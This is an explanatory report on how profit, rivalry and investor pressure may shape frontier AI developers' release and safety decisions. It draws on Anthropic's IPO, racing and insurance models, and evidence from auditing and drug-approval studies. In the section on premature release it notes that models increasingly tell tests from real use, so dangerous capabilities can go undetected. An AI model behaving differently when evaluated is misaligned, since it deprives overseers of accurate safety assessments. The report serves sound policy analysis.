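# Commercial and financial motives in decisions about frontier AI, and how they affect safety judgements

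## What is claimed, who decides, and what would count as evidence

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Managers at these companies decide when to train a model, who may use it and when to withdraw it, and governments increasingly intervene in those decisions. Each decision involves a safety judgement, a conclusion about how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. Many of the people who make these judgements stand to gain or lose money, contracts or access to the technology as a result. Critics inside and outside the industry argue that these interests drive the decisions and bias the judgements.

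Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that the stronger finances would only add to its "resolve to do the right thing", according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The day before the listing, critics including the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl accused the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it raced to build the systems it warned about.

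### Four claims and their rivals

People who see commercial motives in decisions about AI make four different claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others:

- Profit drives developers to release models too early.
- Officials go easy on AI companies because they, or the state, profit from them.
- Governments restrict or spare particular models in order to gain access to them.
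- Developers warn of danger because the warnings are good for business.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, explain why a developer might release a model too soon. Delaying it for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the damage from a harmful model falls on third parties, which economists call an externality. A stock market listing may add to the pressure. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued that if a company makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company.

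Rivalry between firms can produce the same haste even without a profit motive. NPR reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a "race dynamic in the fog of war" among developers and called it a bad thing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. But Fortune (2026) reported that he said Anthropic's staff were motivated by the belief that no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely and had to get there first. Employees who believed this would hurry even if they owned no shares in the company.

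A developer can also release too early because it sincerely thinks the risk is low, or because it has made a mistake, which is easy to do. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might fail to identify which capabilities should be restricted.

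The claim about lenient officials currently centres on the White House. President Trump has called demands for a slowdown "a hoax", and NDTV, relaying an analysis by the *Washington Post*, reported that he holds shares in companies that profit from the construction of AI data centres. A White House spokesman replied that the investments involve no conflicts of interest. The same report offers two other explanations, that the president fears China would gain an economic and technological lead if the United States slowed down, and that he is close to technology executives who favour fast development. Fear of a foreign rival can influence officials who own no such shares. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem that a government has a reason to skip costly safety measures if it believes other countries are skipping them. It is also possible that Trump believes what he says about the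 risk.

Governments that seek access to a model are accused of wanting to use it on their own terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, and Amodei refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had previously kept for foreign adversaries, as WGCU reported. The label could have been meant as leverage. It could also reflect political hostility, since the administration's "AI czar" had publicly accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. A sincere worry about depending on a supplier that can refuse orders would have led to the same label. The motives for the US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are similarly disputed.

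Critics who treat developers' warnings as a sales technique disagree about the danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm that current chatbots do. *The MisAnthropic Statement* takes the catastrophes seriously, but says that Anthropic trades on a reputation for safety that it hasn't earned and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

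The obvious rival explanation for the warnings is that the people who issue them believe them. Anthropic's filing has an unusually long risk section, at 93 pages, but companies that sell shares must by law tell investors about such risks, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out. The warnings also carry a commercial risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company listed its own safety stance among the things that could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" against it.

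### Who decides

In most companies the chief executive makes the final decision to release a model. Staff first test the model and compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, which gives it power over releases even if it never votes on one. Some boards also have a safety committee; OpenAI's can delay a release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect or remove a majority of the directors, though it doesn't run daily operations, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

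The White House sets the US government's general policy through executive orders and the president's choice of department heads. The Department of Commerce controls exports of sensitive technology. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. The Department of Defense buys AI systems, negotiates the terms of their use, and can exclude a supplier it considers a risk.

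These offices have different interests. A president who owns shares could gain from a rising market, a defence official could gain a better tool, and a government scientist who tests models may gain nothing from the result. Anyone who claims that "the government" spared or punished a model for gain therefore has to name the office that decided and what that office, or someone in it, could expect to gain.

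### The money at stake

Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in revenue in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that the company has committed itself to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy—Itself* puts the term of these commitments at 19 years. Spread evenly, they would average about $47 billion a year, more than the company's revenue for those nine months. US securities rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of the interim ones, so the 2026 figures are presumably unaudited. The company's reported net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is a poor guide to its business, because most of it came from changes in the accounting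 value of convertible notes and related liabilities. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

### Incentive, motive and three questions

An incentive is a gain or loss attached to a choice, while a motive is the reason a person actually acts on. For example, a car mechanic who inspects brakes may also earn a commission on new brake pads. The commission gives him an incentive to recommend new pads, but his motive may be that the old ones have worn thin. He has a conflict of interest either way, because his private gain could influence a judgement he owes his customer. A conflict of interest is a fact about a person's position, and someone can have one without having done anything wrong.

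Three questions separate what accusations of this kind tend to run together:

1. Was there a gain to be had?
2. Do decisions follow the gain across cases?
3. Would the decision have differed without it?

The mechanic's pay slip is enough to show a gain, but finding out whether it affects recommendations requires comparing garages. Suppose, with invented figures, that mechanics on commission recommend new brake pads to 40 of every 100 customers, and mechanics on a fixed salary recommend them to 25 of every 100 customers with similar cars. The commission then accounts for 15 of the 40 recommendations. A customer who has just paid for new pads can't tell whether hers was one of those 15 or one of the 25 that a salaried mechanic would also have made. If a commission never leads a mechanic to recommend against new pads, the chance that it made the difference in her case is 15 in 40, or 37.5%.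 So there can be strong evidence of bias across the trade even though any one recommendation would probably have been the same without the commission.

She could also measure the old pads to see whether the recommendation was correct. That wouldn't show why the mechanic made it, since greedy and honest mechanics can both be right or wrong about brakes.

The leading frontier AI developers are few and all have a commercial stake in AI, so an investigator can't compare them with a developer that has none. The investigator has to compare decisions in which a lot of money was at stake with decisions in which little was. There is also no dependable measure of safety to check those decisions against, given the problems with tests that Bengio and colleagues describe. Much of the relevant record stays inside the companies, and Bengio and colleagues find a gap in the evidence even on how far developers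 keep their own voluntary safety commitments.

Decisions about precautionary action are the most informative. Such action means delaying, limiting, pausing or withdrawing a model before anyone has proved that it does harm. The company loses sales or time immediately, but if the precaution works, its benefit is a harm that never happens, which nobody can observe. We would therefore expect a decision-maker who gives too much weight to revenue to take too little precaution, whereas one who simply makes mistakes would sometimes take too much.

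### Why motives are hard to observe

Asking people about their motives is simple but unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. So far as anyone could tell, the shoppers weren't lying. An executive who says that revenue played no part in a release, or an official who says that his shares played no part, may also be sincere but wrong.

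Actions are also hard to interpret, because one act can serve both safety and revenue. A developer that holds back a model loses sales now but strengthens a reputation that may bring in cautious corporate customers later, so admirers will see integrity in the delay where critics see publicity. But if a critic explains every release by greed and every delay by marketing, no decision could contradict the theory. Critics can make the charge testable by predicting in advance, for example, that a developer will loosen its safeguards when a rival launches a stronger model or a fundraising round approaches. If sincere beliefs about risk govern the developer's decisions, its safeguards should stay roughly the same as the financial pressures change.

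Some signatories of the statement against Anthropic have commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. Both are therefore conflicted in the sense defined above. This doesn't make the statement false, and many of the other signatories are academics with no evident stake in a rival.

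Actions that could lose a company money are better evidence of its priorities than promises are. Amodei's promise at the opening bell that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure was easy to make, on a day when the shares closed 17% above their issue price. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told The Korea Times that the real test will come if serving the public becomes expensive. According to HeadTopics, Amodei has said that Anthropic already passed such a test earlier in 2026, when it held back a new model at a risk to sales. To judge how much that episode proves, one would need to know how large the lost sales were, whether the company had the computing capacity to serve the model to everyone anyway, and what it did in other cases where caution was just as expensive.

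## What economic models predict about safety spending and haste

Judging what Anthropic's restraint proves requires some idea of what a developer that cared only about money would have done in its place. Economists model such decisions by assuming that a decision-maker wants one thing, usually profit, and calculating which of the available choices that person would make. The prediction can be compared with what a developer did, but it can't show that the developer acted for the reasons in the model, since one with other motives may make the same choice. Some of the models below predict too little caution, while in others customers or the fear of a shared disaster make caution profitable.

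### Losses that stop at the company's worth

Liability law reduces the externality in a hasty release by making the company compensate its victims, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Victims can't recover the rest from its shareholders, whose limited liability means they can lose only the value of their shares. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets wouldn't cover the damages it might owe. Trout (2025) lists this problem in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* among the distortions that weaken liability as an incentive to take care.

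Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1.75 trillion has a new model ready. Releasing it immediately carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm to other people. More testing would remove that chance, but the delay would cost the company $20 billion in sales. Society's expected loss from an immediate release is $100 billion, so waiting is worth five times what it costs. The owners can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most 1% of $1.75 trillion, or $17.5 billion. That is less than the $20 billion in lost sales, so they release the model. With these figures, the owners' interest conflicts with the public's for any delay that costs between $17.5 billion and $100 billion.

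The cap on losses matters only when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. If the worst case were $1 trillion of harm, the company could pay in full. The owners and the public would face the same expected loss of $10 billion, and neither would gain from spending $20 billion on a delay. Once the harm exceeds the company's value of $1.75 trillion, the owners have no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

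Their real exposure may be smaller than $17.5 billion, because victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm. The government may also rescue the company, which Trout calls charity hazard. But the owners also have reasons for caution. In this example, a company worth more than $2 trillion would wait because its owners have more to lose, although a more valuable company would probably also lose more sales by delaying. A pension fund that holds shares in most large companies would lose money on the rest of its portfolio in a $10 trillion disaster. Managers would also have to live through the disaster, and limits on liability would not protect them from that.

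### A race decided by skill and risk

The company in that example had no rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
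- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters in the race relative to cutting corners, so a team gains a lot by cutting corners when *μ* is small.

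If a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI's chance of failing rises by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they take full precautions.

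With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two such teams would be completely safe. Five would settle at *s* = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for the same values when the teams know more:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

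In this model, information about capabilities increases the danger because a team can then tell when taking risks would improve its chance of winning. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by skimping on safety. If every team's capability is public, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead.

More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a crowded field. At *μ* = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 1.3% to 0.5%. Lower enmity always helps. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, halving enmity doubles the level of safety teams choose, up to the maximum.

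Enmity could represent the profits a team loses when a rival wins, or the distrust of rivals that Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff, so one can't tell from this kind of haste whether money caused it. The model also assumes that teams calculate perfectly, unlike the human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Each team chooses a safety level once and can't respond to the others afterwards.

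### When rivals slow down together

Real developers watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change its speed at any time. Safety research and institutions can cope with capability up to a threshold, which rises at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

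The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with the threshold. When both race, their profits grow faster than when both pace, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is below that figure, racing pays better and firms that start level cannot sustain restraint. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival pulls ahead or catches up. If the hazard exceeds this second figure, a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does, so constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

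When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate that Fudenberg and Koh use, two firms that are level are each worth 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and about 0.34 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing does slightly worse than if it had raced, so two firms that expect each other to race will both race.

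Profit-seeking firms can be cautious if the danger to their own profits is large enough. Faster progress in safety research and more patient owners both favour pacing, while a low hazard discourages it. Concern for the losses of people outside the firms, which the model leaves out, would also favour pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out, it can build a lead before the rival responds. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of their rivals only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that interact repeatedly can use it to detect cheating and respond.

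The number of competitors also affects risk in these newer models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for it. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or the entry of a cautious public developer can improve the outcome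 under some conditions.

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay its release to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. Firms are more likely to race if the first to release gains a large advantage, or if their technologies are very similar.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize

If commercial motives drive haste, developers would go more slowly without a commercial prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies that comparison in a hypothetical scenario. Three developers are moving from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing capacity to devote to making its models more capable, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve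 customers. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower developer is better prepared when it reaches each dangerous level of capability.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

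Gan then calculates a hurdle, which is the reduction in accumulated hazard that one more month of delay must bring before a developer accepts it. It has three parts:

- **Discounting.** Later profits are worth less than earlier ones. At 3% a year, this contributes 0.25% a month.
- **The hazard externality.** Each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two thirds threaten its rivals' value. It therefore demands three times as large a reduction, which adds 0.5 points.
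- **The contest.** A month's delay also worsens a developer's odds of winning the prize, and this adds 7.5 points.

The hurdle for a racing developer comes to about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same research share for all three developers, so as to maximise their combined profits, only the 0.25% would remain. In the baseline, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and removing the forces one at a time gives these results:

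| Forces besides discounting | Hurdle, % a month | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The share of the danger attributed to the prize depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the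 prize.

These percentages aren't estimates of what drives OpenAI or Anthropic. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers devote half their computing capacity to research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. Discounting and the externality supply only 0.75% of an 8.3% hurdle, so the contest has to supply the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the improvement on average, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If that chance is below about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, can reproduce the assumed race. The benefit of delay also assumes that safety knowledge accumulates. If it doesn't, slowing down only adds months of danger, and even the common rule wouldn't slow developers down.

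The common rule is based on the developers' own profits and excludes losses to the public, so in this scenario racing lowers the industry's total expected profits. Each company races because it can't trust the others to slow down. If a single developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, if the accord led every developer to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The same safety spending under a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. Part of the difference arises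 because safer developers race harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%.

A common rule may also conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter developers from working together on safety even when the fear has no good legal basis. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. A developer that cites competition law as its reason for not coordinating with rivals may therefore be sincere, even though the explanation also suits its interests.

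### When customers pay for safety

Customers play almost no part in the racing models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which an AI model's unsafe behaviour costs its buyers money. One provider supplies the model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot and lose reputation if it gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

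The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access. Each firm decides how much to pay for extra safety training on its own data. Finally, the firms compete for customers. The more safety data a firm's model has learned from, the fewer accidents it causes and the lower the firm's costs.

In Tsoy's model, competition pushes firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, and part of its gain comes from customers it wins from other agencies, which adds nothing for the industry as a whole. When two firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, a firm gains a third more from cutting its own costs than the industry does.

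The provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees, so it may invest too little. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but they don't because each bargains alone.

These results assume that accidents hurt the firms' profits. If customers never notice a failure, or if third parties bear the harm, the firms have little reason to prevent it. Fierce competition can also reduce total spending on safety, because it cuts the profits that make the investment worthwhile. Minimum standards and fines for accidents raise spending, although very strict standards could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy analyzes only routine failures, not catastrophes. The main version of the model also assumes that the provider isn't liable for accidents and that they don't damage its reputation.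 This fits a frontier developer poorly, because the public knows its name and often uses its products directly.

Together with the racing models, this suggests that a profit-seeking developer would spend heavily on failures that its customers notice, such as abusive or unreliable answers, and too little on rare disasters that harm everyone else. The size of a developer's safety budget is therefore weak evidence about its motives, and its spending on dangers that no customer pays it to reduce would reveal more.

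### Liability and compulsory insurance

If a company can't pay for the worst harm it might do, the law could require it to buy insurance. An insurer charges for risk in advance, so the company pays for it even in years when nothing goes wrong.

In the earlier invented example, suppose the law required the company to carry $500 billion of insurance for harm to others, on top of what it could pay itself. A fair premium for the 1% risk would be $5 billion. This would raise the owners' expected loss from $17.5 billion to $22.5 billion, which is more than the $20 billion cost of the delay, so they would wait. Any cover above $250 billion would be enough to change their decision, so the insurance wouldn't have to cover the whole $10 trillion. But the insurer has to know that the risk is 1% and drop the charge if the company delays. If it charged the same premium either way, the owners would still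 choose not to wait.

Insurance can also make a company more careless, because full cover gives it less reason to prevent losses. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting its practices, charging riskier customers more, or refusing cover to those who ignore safety rules. Trout finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have set premiums too low to win business, or have encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

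Trout argues that insurance is most useful against catastrophic accidents that arise outside the sale of a product, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. This is consistent with Tsoy's model, in which firms prevent only the accidents that cost them money. Trout proposes a narrow mandate for developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders, would serve the few large developers. The law would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer of its own. Trout doesn't expect such a specialised insurer to appear without government action. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though he states that it didn't fund the research.

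A mandate of this kind has limits that better design can't remove. No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, and insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If a disaster destroyed everything, including courts and insurers, nobody would be left to collect. For the worst cases, the threat of having to pay afterwards can't replace rules that apply before a release.

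Insurance also depends on liability, since a company that courts won't hold responsible has nothing to insure against. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI is testing how far that responsibility extends. If courts make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, its competitors will have to count such harm as a cost of their own decisions, up to what they are worth. If the suit fails, or ends in a payment that is trivial relative to OpenAI's revenue, developers will have little new financial reason to wait.

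## What experiments show about judgement under financial pressure

The economic models assume that a developer knows how dangerous its AI system is and weighs the danger against profit. In practice someone has to estimate the danger, and that person often works for the developer or depends on it for business. Money can lead people to report things they know are false, and it can also change what they believe. Most of the good evidence on both effects comes from fields outside AI where researchers could check judgements against the facts or assign financial stakes at random.

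### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits. The rules already included safeguards against collusion. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

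Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. The old rules continued to apply to 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, which was too little to collect and analyse all the required samples.
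- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. In repeat measurements, only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

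In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This comparison comes closer than most evidence to showing whether a decision would have differed without the financial interest. The new rules would have prevented about four in five false reports, though nobody can say which ones.

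Plants with the new auditors also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 0.5% of readings lowers it to 0.14 standard deviations.

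The trial introduced the four changes together, so it can't show whether taking the choice of auditor away from the plant would have been enough. The researchers think each part needed the others. For example, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an honest auditor would go out of business if the fee didn't cover the tests. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began in the second year. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

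### People who believe their own side

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their figures were wrong, because they hadn't taken the measurements. Safety staff at an AI company may be honest and still misjudge a model in their employer's favour. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied this kind of honest error in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995).

In one experiment, 94 pairs of students received the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for a close guess, and then tried to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both of them money.

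Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file, and others learned them afterwards. When students learned their roles first, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. All the students had the same evidence and a financial reason to guess accurately. The most likely explanation is that students who already had a side gave more weight to the facts that favoured it as they read.

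In a later experiment, the same group found that warning people about the bias didn't help, because people expected it to affect only their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. A developer's employees know whose side they are on before they see any test results. If these findings apply to them, telling them to be impartial will achieve little, but requiring them to write out the case against release might do more.

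However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of money, because each student's role came with both a financial stake and a side to argue for. People can become partisan about a side even when they have no money at stake.

### Sponsored drug trials

Drug research shows how a financial interest can influence results without anyone falsifying a measurement. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to draw favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

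By the usual measures of quality, the sponsored studies were no worse than the others. They more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, a standard protection against bias. A company can run a sound trial and still favour its own drug through the questions it chooses to test, for instance by comparing the drug with a weak dose of a competitor's. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished.

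None of this evidence comes from a randomised experiment. Companies may sponsor trials of products they have good reason to expect will work, so some of the difference may reflect good forecasting. But the review suggests where to look for bias in AI evaluations. A developer whose published results are all accurate still has a lot of freedom to choose which dangers to test for, how hard to try to bring out a hidden capability, and which results to publish.

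### Drug approvals close to a deadline

Government reviewers can also face financial pressure, even with no personal stake in the decision. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and promised quick decisions in return. The target is to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

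In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to have to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. They put the risk at 14% for these drugs and 3% for others.

The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the figures. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also objected that the great majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near a deadline would not be a sign of unusual haste. Carpenter then acknowledged that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said that the FDA's records had gaps too, and published his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals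 Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others.

The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from almost 5:1 to 3:1. Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings can noticeably change the result. The drugs also weren't randomly assigned to deadlines. Reviewers may take until the deadline to decide on the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs might have caused more problems under any timetable. The data are consistent with rushed reviews causing harm but don't establish it.

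If deadlines do have this effect, a government body that tests AI models before release could have the same problem. The developer chooses the launch date, and testers who ask for more time delay a product that the company may be relying on for that year's revenue.

### People in a simulated AI race

In the role-playing exercise *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and companies competing over advanced AI. Its facilitators have described recurring patterns from 43 games, including races that destabilise relations between the players. Such games are useful for exploring scenarios, but the players chose their actions in free discussion, and there was no comparison group.

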